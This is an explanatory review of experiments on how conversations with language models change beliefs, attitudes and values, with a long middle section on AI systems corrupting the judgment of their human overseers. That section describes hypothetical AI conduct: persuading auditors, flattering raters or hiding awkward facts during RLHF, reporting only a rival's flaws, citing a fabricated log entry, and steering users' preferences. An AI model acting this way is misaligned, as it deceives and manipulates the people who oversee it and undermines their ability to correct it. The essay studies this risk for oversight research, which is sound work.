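# Do Conversations with Language Models Change People's Beliefs and Values for Good? The Evidence and What It Means for Human Oversight of AI

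## Beliefs, attitudes and values, and how a lasting change is measured

A written conversation of about ten minutes with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can change what people believe and which policies they support. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 20% and was still down two months later. Models can also increase such belief, as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reported. Political opinions also changed, but most of the change faded. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of the change remained after one month, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg,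 Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that 14% remained after a median of ten months.

Whether such a change counts as lasting, and whether it reaches a person's values, depends on what the researchers asked and whom they compared.

### Four things a conversation could change

A belief is something a person takes to be true about the world, for instance that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone when he killed President Kennedy. This is close to the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Beliefs matter because people act on them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who walks to the fridge because they want a beer and believe there is one inside.

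An attitude is how far a person is for or against something, such as a ban on smoking in parks. Philosophers also count beliefs as attitudes, but here the word has the narrower meaning common in psychology. A moral judgment is a verdict on how right or wrong a particular act is, such as a doctor hiding a diagnosis from a patient.

A value is a standard by which a person judges many acts and outcomes, and it is usually stable. According to Schwartz (2022), one defining feature of values is that they reach beyond specific actions and situations. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) uses the example of honesty, which can matter at work, at school, in sport and in politics, with friends and with strangers, whereas an attitude usually concerns one object.

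Schwartz calls values beliefs tied to feeling, but they differ from beliefs about the world in a way that matters for persuasion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes beliefs, which are true if they match the world, from desires, which are satisfied if the world comes to match them. Values are mostly like desires in this respect, so a photograph can't refute someone's concern for honesty the way it could refute the claim that there was a second gunman.

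A change in one of the four need not change the others. A man might oppose a new prison because he thinks prisons do nothing for public safety. If a model shows him figures that convince him prisons cut burglary, he may come to support the prison, because he already cared about safety. He may also stay opposed, because he cares about fairness too and thinks the courts jail the wrong people. His values are the same in either case. If instead his belief about burglary stayed the same but he came to care less about fairness, his support for the prison could rise by as many points as it would have after he saw the figures.

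Moral judgments have the same ambiguity. Someone who learns that a patient had asked not to hear a diagnosis may forgive the doctor for withholding it and still value honesty as much as before. A rating of a single policy or act therefore cannot show that a value has changed. To show that, researchers would have to see verdicts shift together across many unrelated questions where the value applies, and rule out new facts as the cause.

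*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven experiments that compared models with human persuaders, and treated attitude, intention and behaviour as separate outcomes. Most experiments collect only ratings. In one exception, from the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, so agreeing with the persuader cost them money.

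### The standard experiment

Most of the experiments share one design. In a typical version, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for survey participants. People first passed a short writing test and gave some details about themselves. A computer then picked a political issue at random for each person. Participants answered three questions to rate their agreement with a position on that issue from 0 to 100, and explained their view in a few lines. This first rating is the baseline.

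Studies of conspiracy theories adapt this step, because people believe different theories for different reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked participants to describe a theory in their own words, along with the evidence that convinced them. The model condensed each description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). People who gave a rating below 50 did not continue, because they already doubted the theory. *Science* later published a warning to readers because the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and the public data contained faulty rows, as Phelan reported in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand deposited in September 2026 still show the study's main result, a reduction in belief of about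 20%.

After the baseline, the computer assigns people to groups at random. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, what the researchers did to them caused the difference.

One group then talks with a model instructed to persuade. In the 2025 political study, a conversation could run from two to ten turns, each made up of a participant's message and the model's reply, and the average was seven turns and nine minutes. The 2024 conspiracy dialogues had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The model received each participant's stated reasons and first rating beforehand so that it could answer them directly.

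The other group also talks with a model, but about an unrelated subject. This is called an active control. In recent tests of a debunking chatbot, for example, the control group discussed whether cats or dogs make better companions, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. If the control group did nothing, the groups would differ in more than the arguments they had heard, because only the treated group would have spent ten minutes typing and talked with a fluent, polite model. An active control keeps those things the same in both groups.

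Immediately after the conversation, everybody rates the same statement again, and many studies end there. A follow-up measures the same people again days, weeks or months later. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes follow-ups as rare. *Talk2AI* (2026), which describes a dataset of conversations that the same people held over four weeks, makes a similar complaint. Costello, Pennycook and Rand measured their participants again after ten days and after two months. The longest gap so far is five to ten months, in the 2026 work by Hackenburg and colleagues.

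### From ratings to an effect, and from an effect to retention

The persuasive effect is the difference in average rating after the conversation between the people the model tried to persuade and the control group, in points on the study's scale. Retention is the share of this immediate effect that remains at follow-up. The following figures are invented.

| Average rating (0–100) | Before | Right after | Follow-up |
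|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 40 | 52 | 45 |
| Control group | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| Difference | 0 | 11 | 4 |

The treated group rose by 12 points, but the controls rose by 1 point without hearing any argument, so the persuasive effect is 11 points. Whatever raised the controls' ratings, perhaps seeing the question again or something in the news, presumably raised the treated group's ratings too. At follow-up the effect is 45 − 41 = 4 points, so retention is 4 ÷ 11, or 36%. Ignoring the control group would give 5 ÷ 12, or 42%. In practice, researchers also adjust for each person's first rating, which makes the estimate more precise without changing what it estimates.

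Retention is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, so it can be highly uncertain itself. Suppose the 4 points come with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, from 1 to 7. Then retention could be anything from 9% to 64%, even if the 11 were exact. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment on people's readiness to accept that they may be wrong. The retention ratio after fourteen days was 1.02, which suggests that nothing had faded. But the interval for the loss reached up to 0.091, and the whole effect was 0.187, so the data could not exclude a loss of nearly half.

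A retention figure should also come with the time at which it was measured. An effect that has fallen to 36% of its original size after one month may have levelled off or may still be shrinking toward zero, and only a later measurement can show which.

Studies are hard to compare because they use different measures. Some use a 100-point scale, some use a five-point scale, and others count how many people comply with a request. Cohen's d deals with this by dividing the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings spread around the average. If the standard deviation in the invented study is 22 points, the effect of 11 points is a d of 0.5, a medium effect by convention. Hölbling and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples.

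However, a large d can be misleading. If the standard deviation were 15, the same 11 points would give a d of 0.73. Initial ratings tend to vary less in studies that admit only convinced believers, so the same shift can look bigger there than in a sample of the general public. Percentages can be misleading too. The 20% reduction in conspiracy belief is a share of the starting rating, whereas the political studies report changes in points. A fall from 80 to 64 is a 20% reduction but a 16-point change.

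### What can distort the figures

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme first ratings to be less extreme on a second measurement, even without persuasion. If a study keeps only people who rated a conspiracy theory above 50, some of them will have rated it higher than they usually would, and their next rating will probably be lower. A control group shows how large this drop is because its members were selected in the same way. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs in which the average starting rating was about 81, the control group fell by 1.4 points after talking about something else. That is small compared with the 14.6 points that the treated group lost, but it would be a large share of an effect of two or three points.

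A demand effect is a change in answers caused by participants guessing what the researchers want. An active control helps much less here, because participants who chatted about cats have no idea which answer the researchers want, while those who read three rounds of argument against a conspiracy theory can easily guess. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects which persist for months are hard to explain this way, because few people would go on humouring a researcher for that long. This is a good argument, but it covers only the part of the effect that survived. Some of the effect that disappeared by the follow-up may have been politeness, in which case the true immediate effect was smaller and the true retention higher than measured. Outcomes that cost the participant money, like the charity donation, guard against this better, because participants would have to pay to please the researchers.

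Attrition is the loss of participants between the first measurement and the follow-up. It can seriously bias the results when people drop out because of the treatment rather than at random. For example, people who resented the chatbot's arguments may be less likely to return, which would make the remaining participants look more persuaded than the whole group was. A smaller number of people also leave during a session, closing the window halfway through the conversation.

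One remedy is to assume that everyone who left went back to their first rating. In the invented example, suppose that a fifth of each group never returns. Counting these people at 40 gives averages of 44 and 40.8, so the effect is 3.2 points and retention is 29% instead of 36%. Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran this check in their original analysis for the 14% who missed the follow-up, and the effect remained. In *Just the Facts*, making the same assumption about 26 people who left during the chat lowered the estimate only from 13.1 to 12.5 points. The assumption is cautious unless the arguments moved some of the people who left in the opposite direction from the one intended.

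A measure of retention also has to use the same people both times. If the immediate effect comes from everyone and the later one only from those who returned, a change in who answered can look like a change of mind. Both teams led by Hackenburg therefore computed the two effects from people who answered on both occasions. The 2026 team also reweighted these people to make up for those who did not return, and calculated how far the result could shift under unfavourable assumptions about the missing people.

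### Overseers and oversight

The same measures apply to a smaller group, overseers, whose judgment developers use to train, evaluate, correct or approve an AI system. Overseers include the rater who picks the better of two answers so that a model learns to produce more like it, the engineer who approves a model's change to a program, and the official who decides whether a system is safe to release.

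Scalable oversight refers to methods for keeping human supervision effective when AI systems produce more work, or harder work, than people can check. In amplified oversight, people use AI assistance to judge AI work they could not judge alone. For example, someone reviewing ten thousand lines of code might ask a second model to list the likely faults, question it about the doubtful ones, and base the decision on its answers.

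She brings all four kinds of mental state to the decision: a belief that the code has no backdoor, an attitude for or against releasing it, a judgment that the model was wrong to ignore an instruction, and perhaps a standing view that users' privacy matters more than their convenience. Her conversation with the assistant is much like those in the experiments, and it could change any of these. Often it should, as when the assistant points out a real fault. But Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended could use persuasion on the people who audit them. Overseer corruption occurs when an AI changes an overseer's beliefs or values in a way she would reject if she fully understood how the change came about.

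## The argument that AI systems could change their overseers' values

Corrupting an overseer's values would do more damage than corrupting those of a member of the public, because developers use overseers' judgment to build and release AI systems. A chatbot that persuades a voter to support a smoking ban changes one vote, but if it persuades a rater that confident answers are better than careful ones, the company trains its next model to sound confident for all its users.

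The case for worrying about this comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, starts from three claims: human values can change, some changes are acceptable and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. A workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, makes the same argument in brief. For overseers the argument needs a few more steps:

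1. People's beliefs, attitudes and values respond to conversation.
2. AI systems can cause such changes, on purpose or as a by-product of training.
3. The changes last long enough to affect oversight.
4. Overseers do not notice the changes, or do not correct them.
5. The changed judgment feeds back into the AI, because developers use it to train and approve the next system.

If all five premises are true, overseers could come to approve systems they would once have rejected, and nothing in the process would alert anyone. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be only 33%. But they are probably not independent, because a very persuasive system would presumably also cause changes that last longer and are harder to notice.

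### People's values respond to conversation

Conversations can clearly change beliefs, since people learn things by talking to each other. Values are harder to change. Someone who has cared about honesty for forty years is unlikely to stop after a conversation with an AI system.

This objection weakens the claim about values, but much of the danger remains, because changing an overseer's beliefs is enough to change many oversight decisions. For example, a reviewer who wrongly comes to believe that a program has no backdoor will approve it, however much she still cares about security.

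Stable values can also fail in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, a machine learning program that labels ordinary photographs correctly may mislabel one after a change too small for a person to see. Suppose an overseer has to decide whether it is wrong to delete a model that asks to go on running, and whether saving a copy first makes a difference. Her upbringing did not prepare her for this, so she may have no settled view, and the first fluent argument she hears could persuade her. Even a system built to help her might mislead her, because searching many possible arguments for the one she finds most convincing tends to turn up unusually persuasive ones, whether or not they are right.

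People have a safeguard, because they can reason slowly and notice when their reasoning disagrees with their gut feeling. But sometimes both are wrong in the same direction.

### AI systems can cause the changes

Some influence would be deliberate. A company could tune a model to win reviewers over, or a misaligned system could try to persuade its auditors, the risk that Hackenburg and colleagues raise. Attackers have an advantage because they can score a persuasive model by checking whether listeners now agree. Training a model to protect people from persuasion is harder, because the trainer first needs a way to tell manipulation from useful information.

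AI systems could also influence people without anyone intending it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this possibility mathematically. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, normally uses one fixed reward function, R(s, a, s′). This function scores taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. Carroll and colleagues make the score also depend on θ, the person's state of mind (preferences, beliefs and emotions), and let the AI's actions change θ. The same person may then score the same action differently at different times, so the designer has to choose which version of the person does the scoring.

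In their simplest example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them and scores this at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them at +100. If Bob's state of mind at each moment sets the score, the running total for showing him conspiracy theories is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If doing nothing earns 0, then over any period longer than two steps the best strategy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Other choices of scorer give other results:

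| Whose preferences set the score | Best strategy with Bob |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Convert him, if there are more than two steps |
| Bob's at the end | Convert him, even if there is only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leave him alone, or keep him a conspiracy theorist if he already was one |
| All the states of mind he could be in, none of which may end up worse off than if the AI did nothing | Do nothing |

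Carroll and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on raters' choices, resembles scoring an AI by the preferences a person ends up with. A rater judges an answer after reading it, so if the answer has changed her idea of what a good answer is, her judgment reflects the change. Training then favours whatever made her choose the answer, which might be its accuracy, or might be flattery, an air of authority or the omission of awkward facts. This can happen without anyone intending it or the model planning it.

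One objection is that influence is a poor way to earn reward. Bob is a toy example with numbers the researchers chose, so it shows only that training can favour influence, not how often it does. Changing a rater's standards takes effort that could go into improving the answer, and a rater who spends a minute on each answer may be hard to influence.

The paper allows for such losses and gives a condition under which influencing the person is still optimal for the system. Suppose a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. A system that maximises moment-by-moment scores will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average reward without it.

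This suggests training systems to plan only a short way ahead, but such systems can favor clickbait. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users distrust the recommendations later, so a system that considers only the next click will always choose it, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

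### The changes last long enough

In the 2025 study of political persuasion in the United Kingdom, more than half of the change in attitudes had disappeared after one month. If effects on overseers fade in the same way, the damage might be small.

If a conversation's effect on an overseer's views fades, how much that helps depends on the delay between the conversation and the decision. A rater judges an answer seconds after reading it, and an official may approve a model's release on the afternoon of the briefing. Their views may be back to normal a month later, but the rating will still be in the training data and the model will still be on sale. Fading protects oversight only if someone asks them again before the decision takes effect.

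Overseers also talk to AI systems repeatedly, so small shifts could accumulate. If each day's conversation moved a reviewer by 1 point and 90% of any accumulated shift survived until the next day, the total shift would build up towards 10 points. Real persuasion might not add up like this, since the same argument probably becomes less persuasive with repetition.

The objection is stronger for values than for beliefs. A false belief that lasts an afternoon can get a dangerous program approved. But values are stable, so if a reviewer's concern for privacy dips for an afternoon and then recovers, it is more natural to say she misapplied her values than to say her values changed.

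### Overseers do not notice or correct them

An overseer whose judgment has changed has to check herself using that changed judgment. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he is content with what the AI shows him, so a survey of his satisfaction would not reveal a problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that regularly asking people for their preferences again may not help, because Bob would ask for more of what the AI already shows him.

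Some people do notice, however. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, contains instructions for deciding whether a conversation distorted a user's values. Signs of distortion include a user later saying they were "talked into" a moral position by the AI, resenting having left a moral judgment to it, or adopting its moral framing wholesale and then rejecting it. But the instructions require the user to connect the regret to the AI, and cases without a clear connection count as "Unknown" or "No". This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it means the method cannot find people whose values changed without their noticing, who are the people this premise is about.

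A better objection is that overseers rarely work alone. Companies can use second reviewers, set written standards, and have a reviewer re-rate some old cases to see whether her ratings have drifted. These checks could work well as long as the people doing them have not had the same conversations. If ten reviewers rely on the same assistant, their mistakes will probably be in the same direction, and averaging their ratings will not remove them.

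### The changed judgment feeds back into the AI

Raters' choices become training data, so a shift in their preferences changes how the next model behaves. That model may then shift their preferences further. However, developers can also use automated tests, written rules and ratings from many people, so a change in a few raters' preferences may have little effect on the model.

Whether the loop matters therefore depends on how large each shift is compared with the one before it. If a first shift of 2 points leads to a model that moves raters by 1 more point, and each later shift is half the previous one, the total approaches 4 points. If each shift is as large as the last, the total keeps growing. The theoretical argument does not establish which would happen.

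Developers could try to break the loop by using only judgments collected once, before the overseers have talked to the system. In the table, this means scoring by Bob's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting problem reward lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a patient, Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would keep encouraging those ways of thinking, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

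An AI that keeps serving people's initial preferences may still change those preferences. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) adds a conceptual reason why old judgments become outdated. AI systems change the world in which people apply their values, so words such as "fairness" and "safety" come to cover situations that nobody had in mind when those values were written down. For example, developers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly, and may later find that a clear explanation can differ from a faithful one. Judgments collected before anyone drew that distinction don't show which kind of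 explanation the developers wanted. Overseers have to be able to learn, so some of their changes of mind must be accepted as legitimate.

### Corruption and legitimate changes of mind

*The Value Change Problem* therefore argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that kept quiet about a fault to avoid influencing the reviewer would be useless. But it is difficult to say which changes are legitimate.

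In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) treat persuasion as influence that a person could in theory resist, unlike coercion, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Both involve text likely to convince people to adopt, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken people's control over their own decisions.

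Neither definition refers to the speaker's intentions, whereas other accounts of manipulation require an intention to influence someone covertly. On those accounts, a model that flatters raters only because training rewarded flattery might not be manipulating them, even though the effect on them is the same with or without that intention.

El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Good reasons can lead to a bad outcome, as when someone persuades a babysitter to give a child a nutritious meal and neither knows about the child's allergy. They concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise while shaming a client about his body. Similarly, a code-review assistant could list real faults and praise the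 reviewer's sharp eye in the same message.

Corruption also differs from manipulation in that it describes what happened to the overseer rather than the message. A manipulative message does not corrupt an overseer if it fails to convince her. A message in which every sentence is true can still leave her with a view that she would give up if she knew how the facts had been chosen.

The person's control over the process matters too. A reviewer who spends a week on an argument, looking up the evidence and talking to colleagues, can stop or change direction at any point. Someone who has to approve two hundred changes in a morning, each with a confident summary, has much less control, even if all the summaries are accurate.

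### Three hard cases

Suppose a company sells an AI model and also the assistant that customers use to review it. The company tunes the assistant to turn reviewers against a rival's monitoring software, and the assistant tells a reviewer about a real security hole in that software. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions, this is rational persuasion despite the company's bad motive. Learning of that motive would give the reviewer no reason to doubt that the hole exists, so her belief in it is legitimate.

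If the assistant reports every hole in the rival's software and none in its maker's, she will probably conclude that the rival's product is worse, and she would withdraw that conclusion if she knew about the selection. So a speaker's bad motive doesn't make a true argument wrong, but it is a good reason to ask what the speaker left out.

Suppose that a program really does contain a backdoor, and that the assistant convinces the reviewer of this by citing a log entry that does not exist. A test of whether she ended up with accurate beliefs would count this as a success. But the message is manipulative because the assistant misrepresented information, and another fabricated log entry could convince her of a backdoor that does not exist.

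The case also shows that "fully informed" in the definition of corruption has to mean informed about how the change came about. If it meant knowing everything, including that the backdoor exists, she would keep her belief and the change would not count as corruption. If she knew that the log entry was false, she would go back to being unsure and inspect the code herself, so the change does count as corruption, though the harm may be slight and the warning may even have been worth it.

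The hardest case is a change in values that a person endorses only because their values have changed. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt. She is truly satisfied and approves of what the assistant did, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

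Before the change, Alice would reject it if she understood it, but afterward she would not. Relying on people's later judgment permits any influence strong enough to win their approval, while relying on their earlier judgment would rule out good therapy for Charlie, who at first approves of the thoughts that harm him. Carroll and colleagues consider a rule, the last in the table, that allows only policies that no version of the person would rank below doing nothing. The rule is safe, but in cases like Bob's it permits no action.

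They also observe that a different story with exactly the same numbers as Bob's can make the influence look desirable, so the scores from the two versions of a person are not enough to tell which version to trust.

Overseers can partly solve this problem by asking whether their earlier selves would have accepted the method that changed their views, rather than the conclusion they reached. Before she starts, a reviewer can say that she is willing to change her mind because of tests she can rerun herself, but not because of weeks of praise. She can say this without knowing which conclusion the tests will support. If her view later changes through a method she accepted in advance, she has good reason to treat the new view as her own. The solution is partial because her earlier standards for evidence may have been poor, and she may need to learn better ones.

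### What an experiment would have to measure

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how a person's preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. A control group gives researchers an estimate of this. Each premise needs something more:

| Premise | What to measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Values respond to conversation | Verdicts on many unrelated cases, some of them unfamiliar, before and after | Only the statement under discussion moves |
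| AI systems cause the changes | Raters' standards after working with a model trained on human ratings that has no instruction to persuade | Raters' standards move no more than the control group's |
| The changes last long enough | Ratings at the moment of a real decision, and after many sessions | The effect has gone by the time of the decision |
| Overseers do not notice or correct them | People's own estimates of how far they moved, and how often a second reviewer catches the error | People estimate the shift accurately, or reviewers catch it |
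| The judgment feeds back into the AI | The behaviour of two models, one trained on ratings from people who talked to a persuasive system and one on ratings from a control group | The two models behave alike |

Ideally, the participants would be people who oversee AI systems, doing their usual work. A member of the public with no stake in a question may be easier to influence than an engineer who is responsible for the result, or harder to influence than a rater who is tired after hundreds of comparisons.

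To measure corruption itself, researchers could tell a random half of the persuaded participants, after the conversation, what instructions the model had and which of its claims were false, and then measure everyone again. If only the informed half moved back towards the control group, they had rejected the view once they understood where it came from. If they kept the new view, the researchers would still not know whether the reasons were good or whether the conversation had changed what the participants accept as a good reason. To find out, the researchers would have to ask participants before the conversation which kinds of persuasion they would accept, and compare the answers with what the model did.

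## Experiments that reduced belief in conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a hard test for persuasion. Many psychologists have argued that people believe them to meet a need, such as feeling in control or showing loyalty to a group. If so, evidence should have little effect. Earlier research gave this view some support. Costello, Pennycook and Rand cite a meta-analysis of 273 results in which attempts to weaken conspiracy beliefs had an average effect of only g = 0.16. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes another meta-analysis, in which fact-checking and alternative explanations worked best but still reduced belief only modestly.

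Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that the failures had a simpler cause, which was that the corrections did not address each person's own reasons for believing. Two people who think a second gunman shot Kennedy may believe it for different reasons, one because of the film of the shooting and the other because they distrust the CIA. A leaflet about the film does not address the second person's distrust, but a language model can respond to both people.

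### The 2024 study

In January 2024 the researchers recruited 1,055 Americans for their first experiment, Study 1. The sample matched the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. After screening, they analyzed data from 774 people who believed a conspiracy theory. A random 60% discussed their theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The rest talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

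The researchers instructed the model to use simple language and to "very effectively persuade" the participant to give up the theory. It could not search the web, so it relied on what it had learned in training. Its replies were often hundreds of words long, so three rounds in 8.4 minutes contained a lot of argument.

In the results as first published, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In relative terms, it fell by 21.4% in the treated group and 1.0% in the control group. Among treated participants, 27.4% ended below 50, the "uncertain" point on the scale, compared with 2.4% of controls. Nearly three-quarters of the people who talked with the model about their theory still did not lean against it, although most were less sure.

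Participants in Study 1 rated 15 famous conspiracy theories before naming their own, which might have suggested theories to them. Study 2, with 2,286 Americans, left that step out. The researchers also blocked copying and pasting so that participants could not submit text written by another chatbot. Belief fell by 12.3 points more than in the control group (interval 10.1 to 14.7). In a smaller supplementary experiment, with less attentive participants from another survey company, the difference was 11.0 points.

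The statement people rated often included their own evidence for the theory, so someone could lower their rating because one piece of evidence was wrong and still believe in the conspiracy. To check for this, the researchers looked at 303 people whose theory closely resembled one of the 15 famous ones, which everybody had rated in standard wording. Their belief in the standard version still fell by 12.0 points more than in the control group.

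The effect in Study 1 had a Cohen's d of 1.15, compared with an average of 0.16 in earlier research. Part of the gap exists because the study included only believers, whose ratings had a standard deviation of about 15 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the same change would have given a d of 0.67, still about four times the earlier average.

The researchers measured the people in Study 1 again after ten days and after two months, and average belief had moved by less than one point each time. The interval for the change over two months ran from −2.2 to 2.3 points, so the data are consistent with a loss of about a seventh of the original effect, but not much more. When the researchers assumed that the 14% who had dropped out were back at their first ratings, the difference between the groups was still 12.7 points. Study 2 had no follow-up, so the evidence that the change lasts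 comes from one experiment.

### Committed believers and other beliefs

Belief fell for 11 of the 12 common types of theory, including theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and about COVID-19. The difference from the control group was 10.6 points for the election theories and 11.8 points for the COVID-19 theories.

The conversations worked less well on people who gave the theory the highest rating for importance to their understanding of the world. Their belief fell by only 5.8 points more than the control group's, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. Belief fell by 9.1 points among people who endorsed nearly all of the 15 famous theories. These participants took surveys for money, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand warn that the result may not hold for people who are active in conspiracy groups.

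The conversations also affected theories nobody had discussed. Average belief in the 15 famous theories fell by 3.1 points in the treated group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Two months later, the treated group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level, but this figure doesn't account for changes in the control group. A more convincing comparison uses only the theories each person believed at the start. Belief in these fell by 9.4 points in the treated group and by 3.3 points in the control group, whose fall is probably regression to the mean. After two months, the difference between the groups was 5.3 points (interval 2.3 to 8.4).

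Treated participants in Study 2 said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their intention to join protests supporting the theory did not clearly change, perhaps because few had planned to protest anyway. The study did not check whether participants acted on these intentions.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims from a sample of the conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. In 1.2% of cases, participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The model had instructions to argue against these as well, but belief in them did not fall. It rose by an estimated 6.5 points, though the interval (−39 to 52) is too wide for this estimate to tell us much by itself. The difference in belief change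 between true and false theories was clearer, at 20.6 points (8.0 to 33.1). This suggests that the model succeeded partly because the evidence supported its arguments, but so few people named a true conspiracy that the finding needs a larger test.

### The correction

In February 2026 the study won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, awarded by the association that publishes *Science*. A few months later the journal attached an editorial expression of concern, which warns readers that a problem with an article is under investigation but does not retract it. Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026), a Chinese news report, covered the warning on 13 June.

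The inconsistent screening and the faulty rows were discovered because some values in the article were hard to reproduce from the public data. According to Phelan, an error in merging code had added the extra rows. The authors sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quoted Costello as saying that none of the findings or conclusions would change.

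On 29 September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand deposited the corrected data. These contain 2,094 screened records, 748 from Study 1 and 1,346 from Study 2, and 2,044 of these people rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The original abstract reported 2,190 believers. The revised abstract keeps all the main claims, including that the reduction in belief lasted two months and extended to unrelated theories.

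The figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points come from the 2024 article, and the correction may change them somewhat. The correction removed 26 of the 774 people in Study 1. Even if all 26 had been in the treated group, the belief of each had fallen by 80 points, and the correction made no other change, the average fall among the remaining treated participants would still be about 14 points. The confidence intervals may change too, because the correction uses a simpler method of calculating standard errors than the article described.

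Errors like these are a reason to trust the exact numbers less, but not to doubt the effect. A faulty merge could create an effect in one dataset, but not the same effect in experiments that other people ran with new participants.

### Replications and other theories

Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. This is valuable because most of the later debunking studies share authors with the original. But the article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so we don't yet know how large an effect they found.

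Justin Dollman studied a different group, people who chose to try the chatbot. Around the time of publication, the researchers had opened a public website, DebunkBot, where anyone could argue with the model. It drew more than 30,000 visitors, though most did not finish a conversation. In Dollman (2025), *Debunkbot Analysis*, 61% of the included participants became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain.

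These percentages are hard to interpret because the website had no control group. Its visitors were also unusual. More of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma, and 68% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Some were joking, and the most common pair of ratings was 100 before and 100 after. Dollman thought the site's invitation to test your beliefs against an AI made the exercise feel like a contest that visitors could win by refusing to change their minds. His analysis shows that many people outside a paid survey also report lower belief, but it doesn't show how much of the drop the conversation caused.

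Other experiments also used control groups but tested a different topic or model. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic theory either discussed it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or were placed in one of two control groups. Belief fell substantially compared with the controls. Among participants who began with an unfavourable view of Jews, that view also improved.

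This second result is a change in attitude towards a group of people, not just in belief. As in the earlier prison example, changed beliefs could explain it without any change in values.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested two kinds of persuasive conversation on 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. In one, the model tailored its information to the participant's claims. In the other, it tailored its arguments to the participant's values as well as to the theory. Both reduced belief more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the theory was wrong, and appealing to values had no significant additional effect. The people with the strongest beliefs moved most, which contrasts with the weaker effect on people who considered their theory very important. Both findings can hold because a person can be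 certain of something that matters little to them, and people who start near 100 also have more room to lower their rating.

### Facts or the messenger

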